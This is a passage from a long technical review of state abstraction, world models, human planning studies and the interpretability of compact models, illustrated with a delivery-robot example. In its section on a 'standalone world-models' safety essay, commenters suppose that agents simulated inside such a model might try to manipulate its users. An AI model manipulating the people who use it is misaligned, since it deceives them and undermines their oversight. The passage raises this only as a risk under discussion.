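With two rectangles, plain inverse dynamics does about as well as CF-JEPA on every task except reaching. The split mainly helps when there are many distractors or when the robot takes up little of the image. The cube results are weak evidence about perception, because the robot can succeed even when the camera can't see it, as long as the model has encoded the goal properly. In another task, a simulated arm controlled joint by joint had to bring a cube to within 3 centimetres of a target. With 16 rectangles in view, CF-JEPA succeeded 53% of the time and the sensorimotor model 38%, but the difference varied considerably across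 the three runs.

CF-JEPA was better at pushing the block with two distractors than with none. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the regularisation forces the model to fill both parts of the latent state, so when nothing in the scene is uncontrollable, some information about the block ends up in the part the planner does not use. In support of this, the model trained with distractors also scored 87% on the task without them, and its controllable part contained more accurate information about the block's position and angle. A fixed split can therefore lose useful information when the scene is simpler than the designer expected.

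The researchers acknowledge that the method can't handle distractors that directly interfere with the task, for example by hiding part of it. It also assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part, so they write that the model would have to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot. For the delivery robot, the encoder would have to represent the door in the 128 controllable numbers, because the network that predicts the robot's position could not use the other 64.

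### Videos without recorded actions

Learning inverse dynamics normally requires a record of the actions, which most videos lack. The LAPO model, like FLAM, infers the actions from the change between frames. An inverse model compresses two frames into a short vector, the latent action, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and this vector. A policy learns to choose latent actions, and a small set of labelled examples is enough to learn how to translate them into motor commands.

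If a television is on in the background, most of the change between frames may come from the television. The latent action then describes the programme instead of the robot. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, solve this by changing the loss. Their method, MaskLAM, measures the forward model's error only on the agent's own pixels:

loss = ‖ M ⊙ (predicted frame − actual frame) ‖² / number of agent pixels

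M is 1 on the agent and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. An existing segmentation network, SAM 2.1, finds the agent in every frame after someone draws a box around it in the first. Describing the television no longer reduces the loss, so training no longer favours latent actions that encode it.

An expert made the recordings, and the table shows the resulting policies' performance with distracting backgrounds as a percentage of the expert's. LAPO-Slots first divides the scene into objects. LAOM-Labels is the only method that receives true actions (128,000 of them) while learning its latent actions.

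| Method | Simulated bodies (reward) | Robot arm (success) |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 8 | 64 |
| LAPO-Slots | 5 | 83 |
| MaskLAM | 36 | 83 |
| LAOM-Labels | 57 | 78 |

MaskLAM greatly improves on LAPO, but on the simulated bodies true action labels still lead to much better policies. On the robot arm, MaskLAM came close to its best performance with only 2,000 labelled steps for the final translation. It also doubled LAPO's score on the simulated bodies when the background was plain, perhaps because even a still background uses up part of the latent action. Even with masks shrunk or enlarged by up to three pixels, MaskLAM recovered the robot arm's true actions better than the other methods that learned without labels.

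The models still receive the whole image, because an agent's movement may depend on objects outside the mask. Fechner and colleagues also tried blacking out those objects and found no clear difference in how well the latent actions matched the true ones. They suggest this was because the agents in these tests moved mostly under their own power. In a video of the delivery robot, the closed door would matter more, since a robot pushing against it looks the same as a robot that is waiting. The vase would also be outside the mask, so the model would not be penalised for failing to predict its fall if the robot knocked it over.

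## How much detail to keep, and how people decide

A robot that knows which variables affect its reward still has to decide which of them to represent. An empty battery stops the delivery robot, but if the battery is rarely empty, keeping track of it may not be worth the effort. One approach is to assign a penalty to detail and keep only the detail whose benefit outweighs its penalty. Programs can do this, and experiments suggest that people do something similar when they plan.

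### State abstraction as compression

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies how short a description can be if it may contain some errors. The rate is the number of bits the description carries about the original, and the distortion is its average error by some chosen measure d. If the average error may be at most D, the lowest possible rate is

R(D) = min I(X; X̃), over all descriptions X̃ with average d(X, X̃) ≤ D

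I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that X̃ provides about X. For example, recording which of ten equally common songs is playing takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, apply this idea to states. Their agent observes an expert and has to perform about as well with as few abstract states as possible. The quantity to minimise is

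J(φ) = number of abstract states + β × average value lost compared with the expert

A small β favours compression and a large β favours performance. The researchers know of no efficient way to minimise J, so their algorithm, DIBS, minimises a related quantity:

H(φ(s)) + β × average KL( expert's policy in s ‖ policy of the group φ(s) )

H is the entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to name the current group, so rarely visited groups add little. KL measures how far the group's shared policy is from the expert's. The researchers prove that a function of this quantity is a loose upper bound on J. DIBS starts with random groups. It then repeatedly moves each state to the group that best balances being common with matching the expert, and recalculates the groups' policies.

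Suppose the delivery robot's corridor has the side passage in front of the door. The expert goes forward if the door is open and takes the passage if it is closed. If the robot spends 10% of its steps at this position, and the door is open half the time, merging the two cases saves 0.1 bits. The merged policy is right only half the time, which adds 1 bit of KL in those steps, or 0.1 bits averaged over all steps. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if β is below 1. Merging states that differ only in the song adds no KL, so it is worthwhile for any β.

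The threshold is also β = 1 whenever the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The best grouping merges all states into one below this threshold and has one state per action above it. The grouping by action is close to φ_π\*, which merges states that share a best action and can hide differences a learner needs.

The researchers tested DIBS on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with a goal in the far corner. Abel's thesis reports that with a single abstract state, the policy's value was about 0.45 lower than the expert's, while two states were enough to almost match the expert. At β = 1, DIBS found four states, roughly one for each direction of movement. Larger values of β produced many more states without improving the policy.

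The thesis also tested whether these groups help a new learner. With only 100 episodes of experience, Q-learning did best with the abstraction from β = 1 and worse with coarser or finer ones. With 1,000 episodes, ordinary Q-learning eventually overtook every version that used an abstraction, because merged states limit which policies an agent can learn. How much detail to keep therefore depends on how much data the agent will have, as well as on the task.

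These abstractions came from an expert that had already solved the task. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) points out that the abstract model is also limited to representing the policies it was trained on, so an agent can't use it to plan for new tasks. The paper's method predicts learned Q-values instead of the expert's actions.

### Adding detail as learning progresses

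An agent without an expert could start with a coarse model and refine it later. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for when to do so. It relies on a bound on the error in the agent's values:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error is how much one more pass of a modified Bellman equation would change the abstract values. The abstraction error is how different the merged situations are, measured with a bisimulation metric. The agent should refine its model once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

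For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.02. If the learning error is 0.5, the bound is 5.2. Once practice reduces the learning error to 0.02, the bound is 0.4. More practice with the same model can't bring it below 0.2, so adding detail is then the better use of effort.

Rosas's method compresses actions as well as states. The table shows how much of the original state-action description remained when the policy first became optimal. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key before it can open a door.

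| Task | Exact bisimulation | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive method | States kept × actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95% | 32% | 37% × 86% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33% | 16% | 67% × 24% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20% | 13% | 37% × 36% |

The last column shows where each task can be compressed. In Four Rooms, most of the compression comes from merging positions. In Taxi, it comes from merging actions, since picking up and putting down matter only in a few places. The exact methods keep more detail because they preserve all the values, including those that don't affect the best policy.

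All these tasks were small enough to store in tables, and the program planned with known transition probabilities. It also used an average abstraction error, because the worst-case error in the bound takes a lot of computation. The guarantee holds for the average error only under extra conditions. The experiments therefore support the rule for planning, but don't yet show that it works for a robot learning from a camera.

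### The value of a construal

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, apply the same kind of trade-off to human planning. They call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal. It consists of a subset c of the task's cause-effect relationships, such as "a closed door stops me". Each relationship i assigns a number φᵢ(s′ | s, a) to every possible step (φ here is not a state abstraction), and the construal multiplies the numbers of the chosen ones:

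P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Πφᵢ(s′ | s, a), over all i in c

The planner finds the best plan π_c for this simplified world and then carries it out in the real one. The value of the construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U is the return the plan earns in the real world and |c| is the number of relationships in the construal. VOR stands for "value of representation".

Suppose the delivery robot always represents its position and its package, but can choose whether to represent the door and the battery. Each one it represents carries a penalty of 1, and returns are totals over a day of deliveries.

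| Construal | Real return | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Door | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Battery | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Door and battery | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot should represent only the door. The battery affects deliveries, so the procedure that works backwards from the reward would keep it, but it adds only 0.5 to the return. It would be worth including if the penalty for each element were below 0.5, while the door is worth including at any penalty below 3.

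The return has to be measured in the real world because a plan can look better in a simplified model. If a robot's model leaves out the door, it may predict a perfect return even though the robot will spend much of the day stuck.

### Testing the idea with mazes

Ho and colleagues tested whether people choose construals in this way. In the first experiment, they analysed data from 161 people who steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. A program planned with every subset of the obstacles, 128 per maze, and calculated how likely an ideal planner would be to include each obstacle. People tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that the ideal planner was more likely to include.

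People may remember an obstacle only because they pass close to it. The researchers therefore designed four mazes with critical obstacles, which are far from the best path but matter for planning. Someone who overlooked such an obstacle might choose a route that looks short but is blocked. The obstacles disappeared once participants began to move, so participants had to plan in advance. Afterwards, some participants saw two possible locations for an obstacle and had to say which was correct. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

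Two control groups showed that seeing the maze or moving through it did not fully explain this result. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but watched for a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a planner's path. Even after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the construal model still helped predict what the planners remembered.

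In another version, people could uncover hidden obstacles one at a time with the mouse before moving. This measured attention during planning without relying on memory.

The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors. Some came from search methods that examine promising moves without simplifying the maze, and others were simple distances. They combined all the predictors, then removed one at a time. The table shows how much worse the fit became each time, measured by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra predictors. Larger numbers mean the removed predictor mattered more.

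| Measure | Construal removed | Strongest rival removed | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first experiment | 499 | 1,080 | Distance to the path taken |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | Distance to the path taken |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | Distance to the path taken |
| Uncovering obstacles, original mazes | 292 | 163 | Distance to the best paths |
| Uncovering obstacles, critical mazes | 181 | 94 | Overlap with the route in an empty maze |

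In the first experiment, closeness to the path explained awareness better than the construal model did. The critical mazes provide stronger evidence for the model because they separate relevance from closeness. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people represent what matters for their plan, at least in small mazes that they can see all at once.

Ho and colleagues don't show how people find a good construal, and they say that their search through all subsets of obstacles is not meant to describe what happens in the mind. With 20 obstacles there are more than a million subsets, and the program would have to make and evaluate a plan for each.

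### Attention spills over to nearby objects

People also depart from the ideal construal in systematic ways. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, 2026) reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' data sets and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. They predicted people's awareness of one obstacle in a maze from their awareness of the other six. In the first maze experiment's data, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest obstacles and −0.13 for each of the two furthest. Someone who noticed one obstacle was more likely to notice its neighbours and less likely to notice distant ones. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the construal model's predictions.

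If the delivery robot's attention worked like this, the robot would probably represent the irrelevant vase whenever the vase was next to the door. The robot might also overlook a relevant object surrounded by irrelevant ones.

The researchers added a "spotlight" to the construal model by averaging each obstacle's predicted relevance with that of obstacles within three squares. This improved the fit in all three data sets. In the new experiment, the improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, the original model fit people's reports better.

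People differed considerably in how far their attention spread. Those whose attention spread the most also tended to report the sparsest representations, with high awareness of some obstacles and little of others. This fits the idea that attention works like a spotlight, covering one area and excluding the rest.

Surprisingly, people solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the construal model. The researchers suggest this may be partly because mazes with relevant obstacles on one side were easier to navigate. Nearly everyone did well on the task, so there was little variation in performance to explain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume the ideal construal is always the most efficient for a human brain.

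### Building the model while planning

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with choosing a construal in advance. A planner has to test the plan it made with a simplified model in the full environment to know exactly how good that model is, so finding the best simplification can take more work than planning with everything included.

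Their Just-in-Time model avoids this search by adding objects during planning:

1. Start with only the essentials, such as the moving object, the goal and any fixed walls.
2. Make a plan and imagine taking the next step.
3. Look at the corresponding place in the real scene. If an object is in the way, add it to the model and plan again from there.
4. Forget objects with a probability that depends on how long ago they entered the model.
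5. Repeat until the imagined journey reaches the goal.

The delivery robot would first plan to drive straight to the desk. When its imagined route reached the closed door, it would add the door to its model and try the side passage. It would not need to consider a box in a passage it had no reason to enter. But the new route would start from the imagined position at the door, so the whole route may be longer than the best one.

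Chen and colleagues compared their model with value-guided construal on the maze data and on a new task. In the new task, people predicted where a ball would land after falling through an array of obstacles, and then had to remember where some of the obstacles were. The table shows the correlations between each model's predictions and people's behaviour.

| Measure | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
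|---|---|---|
| Uncovering maze obstacles, first experiment | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering maze obstacles, second experiment | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Memory for maze obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Memory in the ball task, ordinary scenes | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Memory in the ball task, scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The last row is the clearest test. Some obstacles in these scenes deflected the ball without changing which of five buckets it landed in. Value-guided construal leaves them out because they don't affect the answer, but people remembered them well. Other obstacles could change the answer, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulations, and people remembered these less well. People therefore seem to represent what they encounter as they imagine the ball's path, even if it doesn't affect the answer. This comparison depends on counting only the final bucket as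 useful. If people were also trying to predict the path, the deflecting obstacles would matter under value-guided construal too.

The Just-in-Time model also represented fewer objects on average than value-guided construal in 40 randomly generated mazes. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the length of its route, the number of objects it represented and the amount of search it needed. Just-in-Time planning scored best under most weightings of these measures. Value-guided construal scored best when there was no penalty for search and only a small one for representing objects. If the penalty for search was large and the one for objects was still small, representing everything scored best because it avoids repeated planning.

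### Attention when people learn from reward

In the mazes, people knew the rules and only had to plan. Earlier research studied how people learn what matters by trial and error. Niv, Daniel and colleagues proposed in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (2015) that the brain reduces a problem to the dimensions that help predict reward.

In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) used eye tracking and brain imaging to measure people's attention as they chose between options that varied in three dimensions, only one of which predicted reward at any given time. They found that attention affected both how people valued the options when choosing and how they updated those values afterwards.

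A simple model gives each dimension an attention weight and uses it in both places:

value = Σ attentionᵢ × learned valueᵢ

change in learned valueᵢ = step size × attentionᵢ × (reward − value)

Suppose packages differ in colour, shape and label, and a person gives these dimensions weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If a reward is 1 higher than expected and the step size is 0.5, the learned value of the colour rises by 0.4, and the values of the shape and label each rise by 0.05. The person therefore learns quickly if colour matters, but will be slow to notice if the label does.

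Learning also affects attention. Bramlage and Cortese (2021) describe a loop in which attention selects the features used for learning, and the learned values then direct attention to the dimensions that currently matter.

Experiments show that narrow attention can make it harder to adapt when the relevant dimension changes. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* analyses a task where people first learn to choose by one dimension, such as a pattern of lines, and later have to switch to another, such as shape. Many people find the switch difficult. A model that only adds up learned values for each feature predicts no more errors when the relevant dimension changes than when new features appear in the same dimension. A model with attention accounts for the extra difficulty of switching dimensions.

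### Which of these mechanisms suit a robot

Artificial agents already use something close to attention-weighted learning. Senapati and Hanna's mask multiplies each input by a learned weight. In a linear model like the one in their example, that weight scales both the input's contribution to the estimate and the size of each update, as in the equations above. A robot with such a mask may struggle, as people do, when the relevant variable changes, because it learns almost nothing from a variable whose weight is near 0.

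Researchers have also tried compression in artificial agents. Besides Four Rooms, Abel and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their method on the Atari game Breakout, where stronger compression removed details such as the position of the paddle. The agent never quite matched the expert it had learned from. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses rate-distortion theory to choose a simplified MDP for the agent to try to learn in each episode. This could help a robot that has no expert to copy and has not yet learned how its surroundings work.

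A robot could use value-guided construal directly if its model had only a few optional elements and it had a good simulator for testing its plans. With more elements, it would need to learn which ones are usually worth including. The grid-world planner by Zhao and colleagues does something similar by scoring objects and keeping the most relevant. But in the eight-object version, the designer set the number in advance, so the agent did not weigh the benefit of a ninth object against the complexity it would add.

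Just-in-Time planning looks more practical for a cluttered room, because the robot never compares all the subsets. Chen and colleagues note that robot motion planners already use similar methods to delay computation, though researchers have mostly studied how much computing time this saves, not how much simpler the models become. The scenes in their own tasks stayed still and visible during planning, and objects affected each other only at close range. A delivery robot can't check a door around a corner without driving there. It would also miss a door-locking switch at the far end of the corridor, because its imagined route never passes there.

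Researchers have so far used the spotlight to explain human behaviour, and a robot that copied it would represent some irrelevant objects. It might still be a useful starting point for deciding where to look. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that people may have acquired this bias because obstacles in real scenes tend to occur together. A robot could test whether that holds in its own building by checking how often the objects next to a relevant one also matter.

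## Whether a smaller model is easier to understand

People leave obstacles out of their picture of a maze so that they can plan in their heads. If a robot also leaves things out, an engineer might hope to follow its model just as easily. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learned for one task has fewer parts than a model of everything the robot senses.
2. A model with fewer parts is easier for people to inspect.
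3. So a robot that learns to ignore detail becomes easier to understand.

The delivery robot example supports the first premise, since the robot needs 120 states instead of 9,600. Neural networks are less clear evidence for it. For example, CF-JEPA's latent state has 192 numbers no matter how simple the scene is.

The second premise conflates few states, few variables, and variables that people can name. Four models of the same corridor show that a model can have one of these properties without the others.

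| Model | States | Variables | Can people name the variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven variables | 9,600 | 7 | Yes |
| Position, package, door, battery | 120 | 4 | Yes |
| The same 120 states, numbered in random order | 120 | 1 | No |
| "At the desk" or "not there yet" | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The numbered model has the same states as the one above it and fewer variables, but a person would need a 120-line key to read it. The model with all seven variables has 80 times as many states, yet a person can look up how the door changes without thinking about the rest.

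Making a state as small as possible can also take away the names. Suppose the robot's battery holds 0 to 20 units of charge, packages weigh 1, 2 or 3 kilograms, and the desk is 1 to 10 steps away. Each step uses one unit of charge per kilogram. Before setting off, the robot has to choose between delivering the package and visiting a charger. There are 21 × 3 × 10 = 630 situations, but if the robot should deliver whenever it can get there, the choice depends only on whether

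charge − weight × distance ≥ 0

Two abstract states are therefore enough. An engineer watching the battery gauge would see the robot set off with 6 units of charge when it has to carry 1 kilogram for 5 steps, but go to the charger with 12 units when it has to carry 3 kilograms the same distance. Anyone who knows the formula can call this distinction "enough charge", but a network outputs only a number that is high in some situations and low in others. If waiting at doors also used charge, the boundary between the two states would depend on how often people open each door, and no everyday word would describe it.

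A latent state can be hard to interpret even when it merges nothing. A network could store the sum and difference of position and charge, which hold the same information in the same number of variables. Training does little to favor storing position and charge themselves. U-Tree and the input masks avoid this problem because they choose among inputs that already have names.

### When the smallest model is the hardest to read

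*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) derives a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability for an evaluator who builds a simulated world to test an agent before deployment. The simulation should take little compute to run, but it must give every possible agent exactly the same experience as the real environment.

Their tools come from computational mechanics, which studies how different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable process. The interface is the probability of each sequence of outcomes, given each sequence of actions. A transducer is a machine that generates an interface. It has a set of memory states, and for each state s and action a, it gives the probability of producing outcome y and moving to state s′. Many transducers can generate the same interface, so the evaluator can choose among them.

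In one example, a robot has a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A model of the deck itself needs a state for each of the 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. Rosas and colleagues instead model what the robot knows about the deck, using the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states. That is slightly too few, because the order of the colours matters once the first card returns to the top, but even a full record of the colours needs fewer than 17,000 states.

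Bisimulation can shrink a transducer by merging states that behave identically, but it can miss another kind of redundancy. Suppose a test room has a door, a radio and four buttons. Each button sets up one combination: open and on (A), open and off (B), closed and off (C), or closed and on (D). The agent can press a button and then check either the door or the radio, and any check resets the room to a random combination. No two combinations behave identically, so an ordinary transducer needs four states. However, the probabilities for D follow from the other three:

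| Result of a check | A | B | C | A − B + C, which equals D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door is open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio is on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three states are enough if the model may describe D as 100% A, −100% B and 100% C. All its predictions are correct, but nobody can simulate the room by drawing one of these states at random, because a probability of −100% has no meaning. Rosas and colleagues explain that models with such "quasi-probabilities" can always reach the smallest possible number of states, while ordinary transducers sometimes can't. However, nobody can sample or follow the internal history of a model that uses them.

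An evaluator may instead want to know what an agent could learn. For this, Rosas and colleagues use the ε-transducer, which groups two histories together if they give the same predictions for every future series of actions. They prove that it is the smallest model an agent could keep up to date from its own observations. It can still be much larger than a model of the physical world. The delivery robot's door has only two states, but once the robot looks away, the probability that the door is still open changes at every step, and the ε-transducer needs a separate state for each probability.

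Tracing an accident back to its causes requires a third design, a model that can run backwards. Such a model works only if the next state and the latest action provide as much information about the previous state as the whole series of actions does. No single model is best for all three purposes.

The result shows that the second premise doesn't always hold, since the smallest model can be the least readable. It doesn't show that compact models are usually unreadable. Merging states by bisimulation keeps ordinary probabilities, so the delivery robot's 120 states are as readable as before. The theorems also concern only models that reproduce the interface exactly, and these are the evaluator's models, not ones inside the agent. "Interpretable" here is a mathematical property, and Rosas and colleagues did not test whether people understand any of these models.

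### Selecting from concepts that people already use

One way to keep the names is to let the agent choose only from a list of human concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) does this with yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a paddle is above the middle of the screen. One network answers the questions, and a policy chooses an action using only the answers. People have usually picked the questions by hand, but the paper's method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), picks at most k of them automatically.

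The method measures how different two states are by the largest difference in their Q-values:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest D between any two states for which all the selected questions have the same answers. If none of the delivery robot's questions is about the door, the open-door and closed-door states just in front of the door merge, and ε is 0.32. Leaving out the song does not increase ε. By Abel and colleagues' bound for approximate merging, the reward lost is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is too loose to predict performance, but it is still useful for ranking sets of questions.

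Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. DRS uses an optimisation program to minimise the total D over all pairs of states that the questions fail to separate. The chosen questions must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the original policy acts differently. Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version finds the smallest possible ε. In the experiments they relaxed one of its constraints, which was too pessimistic, so the version they tested is supported by its results rather than by the proof.

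They tested DRS on five tasks, keeping a quarter of the available questions each time. When the answers were perfectly accurate, DRS beat the best of three simpler selection rules by 159% at balancing a pole, 28% in a grid world, 5% in the video game Boxing and 44% at dosing insulin in a simulated patient. It did poorly at Pong. When a network answered the questions and sometimes made mistakes, DRS or a variant designed for such errors was best or close to best on all four tasks tested. On a dataset of bird pictures, DRS selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. However, a rule that keeps the concepts whose answers vary most also selected those 112, so this result is weak evidence about which concepts matter for decisions.

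How easy an agent is to understand depends on the task. The pole-balancing agent uses three questions with only eight possible combinations of answers, so an engineer could print its whole policy as an eight-row table. The Pong agent uses 57 questions, and a neural network with two layers of 256 units turns the answers into actions. A person can read each answer but can't see how the network combines them.

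### State summaries written as programs

Agents built on large language models have a similar problem with surplus information. They usually work by rereading the whole record of what they have seen and done before each action. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the record with a short summary that a Python program updates:

new state = φ(old state, latest observation, last action)

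The agent stays fixed. A language model searches for a good φ by proposing changes to existing programs or combining two of them, and the agent tries each candidate on practice tasks. The search accepts a program if the agent keeps at least 90% of its original success rate with a shorter input. It then favours programs that produce smaller states.

Across ten types of household and science tasks in text-based worlds, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the summaries and 80.2% with the full record, a difference that could be due to chance. When given only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the summary, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. The table shows five of the programs.

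| Task | Lines of code | Named fields | What the state retains | Change in input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 278 | 11 | Location, target, destination, object held, places searched, stage of the task | −71% |
| Heat and move an object | 428 | 18 | Target, required condition, state of containers, stage of the task | −69% |
| Classify things | 210 | 12 | Objects and their locations, contents of flower pots, inventory, facts found | −57% |
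| Move two objects | 10 | 1 | The last 40 steps | −7% |
| Study forces | 18 | 1 | The last 40 steps | +5% |

The two shortest programs keep almost everything. Science episodes last at most 40 steps, so the program for studying forces discards nothing. The programs that shorten the input most take hundreds of lines of code to select what to keep. A small state can therefore depend on a long set of rules, and someone who wants to know why a detail is missing has to read those rules too.

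The named fields do make it easy to test what the agent uses. Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of fields at a time from the agent while φ kept updating the full state. Hiding the fields that track progress lowered success by 36 percentage points. Hiding the goal had no measurable effect, because the goal is also in the instructions. Yet in the household tasks, the agent mentioned the goal more often than any other kind of field. In a cleaning task, the agent never named the record of which objects were clean in its written reasoning, but hiding that record cut success from 73% to 4%. Without it, the agent kept cleaning the same object until time ran out.

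These summaries are readable largely because a language model wrote them in Python, with fields for things people have words for. Making them small leaves them slightly less readable, because the researchers asked for compact field names in the search. One program stores an organism's stage, name and location under "s", "n" and "l". The researchers call the programs directly inspectable but did not measure how well people understand them.

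### Grouping states by what the policy uses

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and builds a readable summary afterwards. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, sort a trained policy's states into a few groups, each with its own attention map, which gives every input variable a weight between 0 and 1. The method blends each state s with a baseline state, usually the one in which the agent starts:

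masked s = weight × s + (1 − weight) × baseline

Training adjusts the groups and weights so that the policy acts almost the same on the masked state as on the real one. It also favours small weights and clear-cut groups. The result is a diagram with one box per group, arrows showing the probability of moving between groups, and a list of the variables that matter in each group.

Bekkemoen and Langseth tested whether the groups capture what the policy does by giving each group a single action and letting this simplified policy control the agent. The table compares average scores, and higher is better in every task.

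| Task | Groups | Original policy | One action per ASAP group | One action per group of similar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 44 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 51 |

Five groups reproduce the pole-balancing policy's perfect score, and eleven come close to the original policy's score in Flappy Bird, where a single mistimed flap can end the game. This is good evidence that the groups represent the policies faithfully.

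The weights are easy to misread, though. A weight of 0 means the policy acts as it would if that variable had its starting value. The loaded delivery robot can move forward until it reaches the desk, so ASAP could give every variable a weight of 0 along the corridor, including the position that tells the robot when to stop. ASAP also needs a short list of variables that already have meanings. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by inspecting the results of several runs. They note that the diagrams don't suit people without knowledge of the domain, and left tests with users to later work.

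### Readable world models as a safety strategy

The methods so far explain one agent on one task. *Research Agenda*, a September 2025 essay on "standalone world-models", is far more ambitious. It proposes a model of the world that has no agent attached but is powerful enough to help solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. People would read the model and use what they learned, for example to design methods for interpreting neural networks. The model would be written in symbols, so reading it would be like studying a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together.

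Human working memory is tiny, yet people understand economies and organisms by dividing them into parts and then explaining the whole in terms of the parts. The author infers from this that the world itself divides into steps that are each simple once one knows the previous ones. On this view, the shortest exact description of a large body of data would use this structure, because anything shared by many parts would need to be described only once. If the length is measured in a language people can read, such as Python, then even unfamiliar concepts should have short definitions built from familiar ones. A neural network would be a long definition, since every parameter would add to the length.

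Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed. The author attributes this to searching through symbolic structures, and proposes that only the final model has to be symbolic. How to learn such a model is mostly an open question. For one of the three subproblems, dividing raw data into samples of the same underlying structure, there are only preliminary ideas.

In the comments, one reader objected that a model needs an agent's goals to direct it, because there is endless detail to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts. The author replied that people could choose the training data, and that a good model would store basic concepts for its users to combine as needed. People, rather than the agent, would then choose what to model, much as they do through ConfigWM's clean training images.

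Another reader cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that powerful predictors must be complex. The author answered that complexity in this sense only means a long description. Wikipedia is far too long to hold in one's head, but people can find and understand the article they want. This answer seems right, and it means that the agenda depends more on good organisation than on small size.

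A third objection was that the world contains agents, so an accurate model would have to simulate them, and some of these simulated agents might try to manipulate the model's users. The author suggested training on physics or biology alone, and representing any agents only in outline. Others worried that someone could attach a powerful model to a reinforcement learning agent, which would defeat the purpose. In response, the author proposed sharing the riskiest ideas only with trusted people.

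The weakest part of the case is the claim that a short model will be readable. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce obscure programs, and the author expects some of this but considers it fixable. The author also argues that using a readable language lengthens the description by no more than a fixed amount, because a program can translate between any two general-purpose languages. This argument does not limit how long the description takes to find. Chittepu and colleagues' programs are modest evidence that automatic search can produce readable models, though only for small text-based worlds and with a language model already trained on code written by people.

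### Tests with people

To test the original argument directly, researchers could show some people the delivery robot's 120-state model and others the 9,600-state model, then ask both groups what the robot will do next. There seems to be little evidence of this kind, as the available studies mostly test other kinds of explanation.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a world model. The researchers trained a Dreamer-style agent to make coffee in a simple game world, along with a second model that runs backwards in time. When the agent failed, the backward model generated an image of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. In a randomised trial, 70 people watched four failures and picked the cause of each from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened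 to it. Those who also saw the generated images understood the causes significantly better. But each model has 25 million parameters, and the participants did not have to read either one. They also explained past failures rather than predicting behaviour.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) did test how well people could predict an agent's actions. Participants guessed the agent's next action, read an explanation and guessed again. They were significantly more accurate with explanations a language model wrote using the paper's method than with no explanation, and about as accurate as with explanations by human experts. This shows that a good description in words helps, whatever the size of the model behind it.

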